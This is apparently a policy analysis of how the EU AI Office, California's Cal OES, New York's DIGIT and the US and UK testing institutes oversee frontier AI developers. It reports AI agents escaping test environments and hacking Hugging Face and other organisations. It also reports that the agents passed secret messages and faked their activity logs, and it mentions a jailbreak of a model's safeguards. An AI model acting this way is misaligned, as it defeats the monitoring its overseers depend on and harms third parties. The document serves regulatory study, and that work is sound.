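The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year officials dealt with companies informally. In July 2025 the Commission had published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta did not, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

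The AI Office faced a difficult first test shortly before the powers took effect. In July, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cyber security tests because a configuration error had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

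The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

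In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that officials could restrict or recall models in extreme cases, and said the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

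On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted to ECO that the companies had reported incidents but that officials had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw in 2023 that a duty to report would not reveal what the developer had not noticed.

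The Commission is planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps in December, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It has not yet fined any company under the Act's rules for AI models.

A case may depend on whether the Act covers the two incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption applies to both. However, Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission could argue that a company which let its agents escape during a test had failed to manage such a risk. The argument is plausible, particularly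 if the company already had the same model on the market, but no court has ruled on it. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office's jurisdiction will have a gap like the one in the American plant-pest rule, under which jurisdiction depended on how a developer had made a plant rather than on what the plant might do.

### Arguments over size and independence

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research organisation, thinks the office should concentrate its few enforcement staff on the companies with the most capable models and start using its powers before a serious accident. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Commission has responded by requesting 38 more posts. If it gets them all, the two main enforcement teams would have about 110 people.

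More staff would not be enough if they only read what companies send them. In November 2026 campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want officials to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. HSE's inspectors could compare a safety report with the plant it described. The Commission's planned test environments would allow some of these checks, but they cannot show what happens inside a company while it is developing a model.

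Critics doubt the AI Office's independence because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade and depends on governments for support. *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, argues that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible regulator. The Trump administration has treated European digital rules as an attack on American companies and threatened sanctions against officials who enforce them. A commissioner might delay a case for fear of tariffs or start a weak one to look tough. Bruegel also warns that the term "systemic risk" is still vague enough for officials to use it for political ends.

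There is less agreement about the remedy. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) describes a proposal by Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen, an independent analyst. They count 315 bodies that help enforce the EU's digital laws and want a single enforcement agency. But Bruegel (2026) examined the idea law by law and recommended an independent agency only for online content. It concluded that such an agency may not suit the AI Act at present. Moving enforcement now would also disrupt an office that has barely started to enforce the Act, even if supporters of the move might like the result in ten years.

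The Commission has maintained that its digital rules are not open to negotiation in trade talks. Its best evidence is that in July 2026 it announced fines of €890 million for Google under another law, to which President Trump responded by threatening that the EU would pay "a very big price". The fines show that the Commission can act against a large American company despite political pressure, but not that pressure never affects which cases it opens or when. If it postpones the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic until January, outsiders will struggle to tell whether officials needed more time with the evidence or commissioners wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington.

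## California and New York: an emergency office and a financial regulator

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that the European AI Office has been questioning, are both based in San Francisco. California requires them to report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. From January 2027 they must also report to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Neither body had overseen AI developers before.

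The two laws cover the same few companies. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, and most of California's requirements apply only to large frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

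The computing threshold is ten times the European one. A model with 400 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion fragments of text, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would have the strictest duties in Europe and none under these laws. To cross the American threshold, it would have to learn from about 42 trillion fragments:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³

The revenue threshold spares small companies, but it also spares a company that has raised billions from investors and has little revenue so far. Such a company must still report incidents in California, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

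### How California gave up a dedicated body

California first considered a dedicated authority, the Frontier Model Division. Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have created it to receive developers' safety certifications and charge them fees. Anthropic and others asked legislators to drop the division, and they did that August. The bill they passed put a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which manages the state's purchasing, technology and personnel.

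The board would have had seats for an expert in AI safety, an expert in weapons of mass destruction and a specialist in protecting critical infrastructure from cyber attacks. GovOps would have written regulations, such as updates to the definition of the models the law covered. But according to the bill's text on LegiPlex, the regulations could not take effect until the board approved them. This veto would have given the experts the strongest position on Freeman and Rossi's scale. The bill also required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

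Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". But SB 53, the Wiener bill that he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models. The main difference is that SB 53 demands less of their developers. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not create a board.

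SB 53's approach came from a report by experts whom Newsom had asked for advice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting the law into practice, explains that regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting too long may let the public come to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which can guide later laws.

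An earlier draft of SB 53 had the Attorney General run the incident reporting system, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows that legislators then changed the bill so much on the Assembly floor that the committee had to hold another hearing on 11 September 2025. The new version sent the reports to Cal OES instead. That change came too late for the bill's cost estimate to include Cal OES, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

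Cal OES had some relevant experience. Its Cybersecurity Integration Center shares warnings about cyber attacks with companies, local governments and federal agencies. A 2024 law (*Government Code section 11549.65*, Public.Law) had also required the office to analyse how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. Its staff therefore knew a good deal about the possible effects of a catastrophe and how to respond to one, but they had much less experience with regulation or with how companies train and test models.

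### What happens to an incident report

Under SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, Cal OES receives reports, the Attorney General enforces the law, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions as the technology develops. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that one of its models has been deceiving the people who monitor it.

1. The developer decides whether this is a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds. Two involve death or injury, after either a loss of control or a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly an event with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is deception that undermines the developer's own monitoring and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to bring out such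 behaviour.
2. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. This may be the police, as a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes.
3. Otherwise it has 15 days from the discovery, so it must report to Cal OES by 16 March. It gives the date of the incident, a short description, and the reasons why the incident qualifies.
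4. Cal OES reviews the report. It may pass it to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider trade secrets and security. Counsel Stack reproduces this section of the law, which also exempts the reports from California's public records act.
5. If a large developer fails to report, the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Nobody else can sue over a missing report.

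From 2027, Cal OES must also publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports. Large developers separately send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. They do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

SB 53, whose text Sidley reproduces, mainly requires Cal OES to set up the channels for these documents. The office cannot demand further evidence, enter a laboratory or test a model. It can make rules only on which federal requirements a developer may follow instead of California's. HSE's inspectors, by contrast, could visit a chemical plant to check the firm's report.

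### The attack that nobody had to report

The law's first large test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure accurately how well they could hack. According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to outside software libraries. They moved through OpenAI's research network to the internet, then attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test.

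At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, the head of homeland security at Cal OES, told legislators that the incident did not meet the threshold for a report. The attack had not injured anyone. CalMatters' transcript shows that a member also asked whether the portal had received any reports. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but he gave no number. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local.

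Whether the incident met the threshold may have been less clear than it sounded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception that undermined OpenAI's monitoring. KQED interprets the exception for tests as covering the incident, but a stricter authority could have argued that it did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. That authority would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Cal OES had no power to demand the logs that might have settled the question.

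Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Mission Local reports that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened his own investigation.

Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cyber security incident. That is fair, and a lower threshold would bring in many trivial reports. But Britain's cyber regulations had a very similar weakness, and officials in both places learned of near misses mainly when companies chose to report them. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he may be right, but he wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said so.

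After the incidents, when the law had been in force for seven months, Cal OES briefed developers on their duties and began writing procedures for deciding which agencies should respond to a serious report.

### Two positions and one known specialist

The Governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 would give Cal OES two positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53, and the Attorney General's department eight positions and $2.2 million. For comparison, the same budget paper includes a request for three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. These are proposals from March 2026 and may change, as the Senate subcommittee's staff recommended leaving them open.

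Two people may be enough to run a portal and read what arrives, since only a few companies file reports, but they are not enough to check whether the reports are true. Cal OES has about 1,900 positions, and its managers have more urgent problems than AI. Its replacement for the state's emergency telephone system was due in 2022, has cost $457 million so far, and will probably not be complete until 2030. Biber's theory would predict that an agency in these conditions will neglect a small new duty.

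One person who worked on the experts' report had predicted that the law's practical effect would depend on how the state enforced it, and that the agencies' resources would matter a great deal (CalMatters, 2025).

Cal OES has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped to write *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford. A person who can read a safety report critically could make a real difference in so small a team. But Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, who are also credited in the document, have since gone to Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and describe several questions the state faces in carrying it out, such as how much detail developers' safety frameworks should contain and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

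### New powers without a named holder

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered GovOps to recommend stronger laws within two months, in consultation with Cal OES and outside experts. GovOps published its report on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and use. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to contain and shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

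These powers would turn California from a collector of reports into a regulator, but the announcement assigns them to "the state" without naming an agency. Cal OES is one obvious candidate. GovOps is another, because it wrote the report, is already responsible for speeding up two new laws on independent checks, and would have housed the board that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The powers need not all go to the same body. Writing standards takes technical staff, long consultation and a good understanding of how developers work. An emergency shutdown may require a decision within hours, while hospitals and businesses depend on the model. Cal OES is used to such decisions, but it would need someone available who could tell whether a company's warning was serious or its reassurance was wrong. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the Legislature will have to decide which body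 gets which powers.

### Who checks the developers

California is also seeking expertise from outside the government. SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI models for safety. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The July version of SB 813 would also have created a new state body, the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to the title of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The Governor's November summary of the signed law mentions only the framework.

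According to KPMG (2026), Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law in mid-2026, drawing on the laws of New York and California. The main difference is that large developers in Illinois must undergo an independent audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Advocates had wanted the same requirement in California and New York but failed to get it into either law.

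Outside verification suits a state with few specialists. Officials would judge a handful of verifiers instead of every model, and verifiers could probably pay specialists more than the state could. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, one of the four experts who advised on the November report, has argued for years that governments should license private regulators and hold them to public goals.

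A verifier may become too agreeable to the company it checks, as with the building inspectors whom English developers could choose. Standards of independence help, but who selects and pays the verifier also matters a great deal. Newsom's September order asked for advice on placing a "designated" organisation inside each company's laboratories, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports. If the state designates the verifier, the verifier has less reason to please the company. A legal right of access would also prevent the kind of restrictions that METR accepted from OpenAI.

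California would still need its own experts under a system of verification, because a state official would need much the same knowledge as a verifier to notice that the verifier's tests were weak.

### Why New York chose its financial regulator

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 looked more like California's arrangement than the final law does. Developers would have reported incidents to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency division. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, largely to match California's wording. But the rewrite sent the reports to a new Department of Financial Services office called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust.

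The department had regulatory experience and a funding model that an emergency division lacked. The state formed it in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments, and it has long written rules, examined companies and imposed penalties. It had also regulated two fairly new subjects, virtual currency and cyber security. The companies it supervises pay for most of its work, and AI developers could be charged the same way.

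There may also have been a political reason. Both states elect their attorneys general separately, while the heads of Cal OES and the Department of Financial Services answer to the governor. In both states, an earlier bill would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, and the final law sent them to a body under the governor. Neither governor gave this as the reason, but the change fits Freeman and Rossi's point that a choice of authority can be a bargain over control as well as a judgement about competence.

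DIGIT has wider powers than Cal OES. It can make rules to carry out the Act and charge large developers for the cost of its work. Developers must register with it, publish safety frameworks, file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. DIGIT will publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. The Attorney General takes offenders to court, where penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Her office runs a separate portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development.

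Marc Gilman, the office's first full-time employee, became deputy director in September 2026. Spangler reported that registration would begin in November and enforcement in January, which left Gilman little time to build a staff. Gilman has regulatory skill, but the office will have to look elsewhere for knowledge of models.

### The department's record with bitcoin and cyber security

Virtual currency is the closest precedent because the companies were new to the department. The department sent subpoenas to 22 of them in August 2013, held hearings the following January, published a draft rule in July 2014 and finished it in June 2015. The rule required companies that dealt in virtual currency for New Yorkers to get a licence, hold enough capital, protect customers' assets, keep records and guard against money laundering. The department took almost two years to go from subpoenas to a final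 rule, even though theft, fraud and money laundering were familiar problems to a bank regulator.

Licensing was slow, and by January 2017 the department had issued only three licences, along with charters for two trust companies. About ten companies, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New York instead of applying. Critics called the rule a burden that drove away new business. Its defenders could later point to FTX, an exchange with no New York licence that collapsed in 2022 owing its customers billions.

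A licence did not guarantee good conduct, however. Coinbase had held one for six years when it agreed in January 2023 to pay a $50 million penalty for weak controls on money laundering. It had built up a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions. The department also could not charge licence holders for their continuing supervision until 2022, when it gained the power to do so and could expand its specialist team to about 60 people. DIGIT has that power from the start, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the earlier scheme.

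The department's cyber security rule took effect in March 2017, a year before Britain's cyber regulations. It requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to test their defences, put a qualified person in charge of them, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A senior officer or the board had to certify each year that the company complied. The department created a cyber security division in 2019 and brought its first charges in July 2020. In the spring of 2021 it agreed penalties totalling $6.3 million with three groups of companies.

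Britain's twelve cyber authorities had imposed no fines by their 2022 review. Much of the difference between them and New York's financial regulator probably came from the regulator's older powers. Its examiners already visited banks, could recommend action against their licences, and did not depend on other ministries for money. It also dealt with a single sector, so it could write one rule in language its firms understood.

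The department's record is fairly good evidence for one part of the case for DIGIT, that the department can write a detailed rule on a technical subject, revise it and punish companies that break it. But the cyber security rule covered companies the department had supervised for years, and the virtual currency rule covered harms it understood. With frontier AI, both the companies and the main hazards are unfamiliar, and a bank examiner's experience does not help in judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

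DIGIT also has less leverage over AI developers than its parent department has over banks. Developers register but do not need a licence, so the office cannot threaten to withdraw one. However, they are unlikely to leave as the bitcoin companies did, because they would have to give up a very large market to avoid filing a few reports.

### Receiving reports or making rules

California and New York will soon collect much the same information from the same companies, so it is useful to compare what each state can do with it.

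| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to make rules | Only on which federal requirements can replace the state's | Rules to carry out the Act |
| Source of money | General taxation | Charges on large developers |
| Goes to court | Attorney General | Attorney General |
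| Duties began or begin | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Rule-making could matter if there were another attack like the one on Hugging Face. The state laws have nearly identical definitions, so New York's might not require a report either. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change this. In New York, DIGIT could clarify by rule what developers must tell it, and perhaps ask for more. It could not rewrite the Act, and a court could strike down a rule that exceeded its authority or that it failed to explain, as happened to the US Department of Agriculture's rule on engineered crops.

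An office with its own rule-making powers can keep revising its requirements without waiting for a scandal to get legislators' attention. Rule-making is not always quicker than legislation, however. The virtual currency rule took almost two years, while GovOps produced its recommendations in two months. Such an office also has to employ people who understand the subject well enough to draft rules and defend them. Their expertise may prove as valuable as the rules. Similarly, having to prepare environmental statements led American agencies to hire biologists. Cal OES has no such regular work, because its legal task is complete once the portal works and the summaries go out.

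The best argument for a body that only receives reports is that companies may speak more freely to it, as British companies do to the National Cyber Security Centre. Snow told the Assembly that OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating with Cal OES beyond their legal duties. However, Cal OES may pass a report to other state agencies, including the one that sues, so a cautious company lawyer would not treat it purely as a friendly adviser. Cal OES also has little expertise to offer in return. If voluntary answers are inadequate, it cannot escalate on its own, whereas the European AI Office could send the two companies formal requests.

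Developers also face different deadlines for the same event. A company that discovers a reportable incident on 1 March 2027 has until 4 March to report it to New York and until 16 March to report it to California. New York's three-day limit gives officials a better chance to warn others, but a first report may be little more than a guess. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI needed days to connect the intrusion with its own test.

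OpenAI supports having similar state laws and hopes they will become a national standard in practice. MultiState reports that the company calls this "reverse federalism". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists comparable bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If the laws remain this similar, a rule from DIGIT could influence safety practices far beyond New York, because a developer is unlikely to maintain separate practices for each state. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy, and some bills in Congress would override the state laws altogether.

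## Expert institutes without legal powers in Washington and London

California and New York gave legal duties over frontier AI to offices that knew little about it. In 2023 the American and British national governments had instead set out to hire people who could test the models, but gave them no power over the companies that made them. The American testers work in a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The British testers work at the AI Security Institute. Both bodies are technical advisers, so they depend on companies for access and on other officials to act on what they find.

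### Two institutes from the same month

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute grew out of a task force that the government had given £100 million earlier that year. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after their release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company.

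Both institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain made the change in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would remain part of the agency. After President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, the centre changed its name again, to CAISSI.

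NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This last duty could conflict with its testing. If the centre published evidence of a serious danger in an American model, a European regulator could use it to justify the kind of rule the centre is supposed to oppose.

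Published figures for the centre's budget differ, mainly because some include a loan. In July 2026, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gave it as $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the two years before. That summer, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan that the centre can spend over two years. Transformer also reported that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) used the $10 million figure and called it about one-eighth of the British budget. The two comparisons imply similar British funding, a little under $90 million and about $80 million.

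### A director for four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director, but the White House forced him out after four days. According to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, which cites the Washington Post, it acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with the company. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight* reports that in February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

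Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the centre. In May, White House officials who were finishing an executive order on AI model testing told the centre to take down an announcement that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### The voluntary review order of 2 June

Anthropic's Mythos, a model capable of carrying out cyber attacks, had unsettled an administration that preferred to leave AI companies alone. The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still opens with a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. But it also created the administration's first system for examining models before their release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how the system should work:

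1. Within 60 days, a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, develops classified tests of how well a model can hack.
2. A developer may ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other senior officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
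4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the NSA's director must consult. NIST was one of the agencies involved in the 60-day work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

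The NSA was a reasonable choice for testing a model's hacking ability, since its staff have practical experience of hacking and can use secret information about attackers. But the tests cover only cyber attacks, whereas the centre also looks at biological and chemical weapons. The criteria for the threshold are secret, so outside researchers cannot comment on them. A company can work out whether a model exceeds Europe's computing threshold, but it may not know whether the NSA will count the model as covered until it asks.

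Some officials complained that the order told a new group to do what the centre was already doing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the following week, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. A national security memo from the same period named the security officials who would deal with AI threats and left the centre out. OpenAI lobbied for the centre to keep its role and get more resources. The company praised the centre's testing, but a developer also has a reason to prefer an examiner that cannot stop a release.

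### How far the tests counted in June

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used a compulsory power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, a Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

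The department relied on its Export Administration Regulations, according to Dasgupta's *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026). Officials had previously applied export controls to AI mainly through chips and other hardware. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of these powers in this way. Export law suited the government's immediate purpose because it already existed and worked quickly. But it normally governs who may receive a technology, and here the government used it to decide whether a product was safe enough to sell.

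Anthropic and US officials gave different accounts of the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described only one narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that this exposed a few minor, known flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways around the safeguards, while Anthropic believed that somebody else had shown them one.

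Anthropic says that the American government, the British institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, and that nobody found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Transformer reports that the centre also seems to have tested the model in the days before the shutdown, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical abilities. The centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

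Lutnick's department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence than some of the others. Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, also took part. So the testers worked in the same department as the officials who could act on their findings, but had no right to be heard before the department used its powers. This put the centre at the weakest end of Freeman and Rossi's scale.

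Expertise probably counted for more in undoing the ban. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, although it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to find a way to restore access. The government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. No statute requires officials to approve such models, but CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

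In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for future models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) takes these terms from a letter by Lutnick that Reuters had seen. The government obtained some of the promises a regulator would normally write into a rule, but through private negotiation with one company.

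OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first offered it only to partners whom officials had vetted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg reported that both companies told officials these measures were excessive. The companies had an interest in saying so, and a jailbreak that looks trivial to a developer may worry someone who knows what foreign spies are doing. The government has not published its evidence, and it had just told its civilian testers to stop publishing theirs, so outsiders cannot judge whether the ban was justified. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law provides a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

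### Closer to the president

Fall resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting head. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* adds that the White House launched Gold Eagle in July to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre.

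The ban on publishing was incomplete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, examines a Chinese model released only 22 days earlier. The testers found its overall abilities similar to those of an American model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities similar to those of one from February 2026. NIST (2026) released the findings on 17 July. The centre has also continued to write guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. But the centre has not resumed regular public reports on models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The public can read a detailed government assessment of a Chinese model but nothing comparable about Fable 5, which the government had banned a month earlier.

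On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it answers directly to the president and Wiles. Trump said its aim was continued American leadership. Days earlier, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with him, promising to use independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from breaking into others. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep these promises.

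Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also thinks the new leaders treat AI safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and so neglect risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Informal reporting adds to these concerns because Congress and the courts cannot easily find out what instructions the staff received.

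Supporters of the move think that closeness to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The events of June help their case, because the centre was formally part of a civilian science agency and the people who made the decision could largely ignore it. A tester who reports to the White House at least has a chance to speak before the president's advisers decide. But access to the president does not last. Cairncross won the argument over the centre's reports in June, and the White House fired him in November (Lim (2026), in *White House fires National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross*).

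The two sides agree more than it seems, since the centre could advise the White House privately and also publish its results on a fixed timetable, with secret details removed. Officials could still overrule the testers, but they would know that the public would later see the evidence. At present, the centre has no secure role in decisions and no established way to report its findings to the public.

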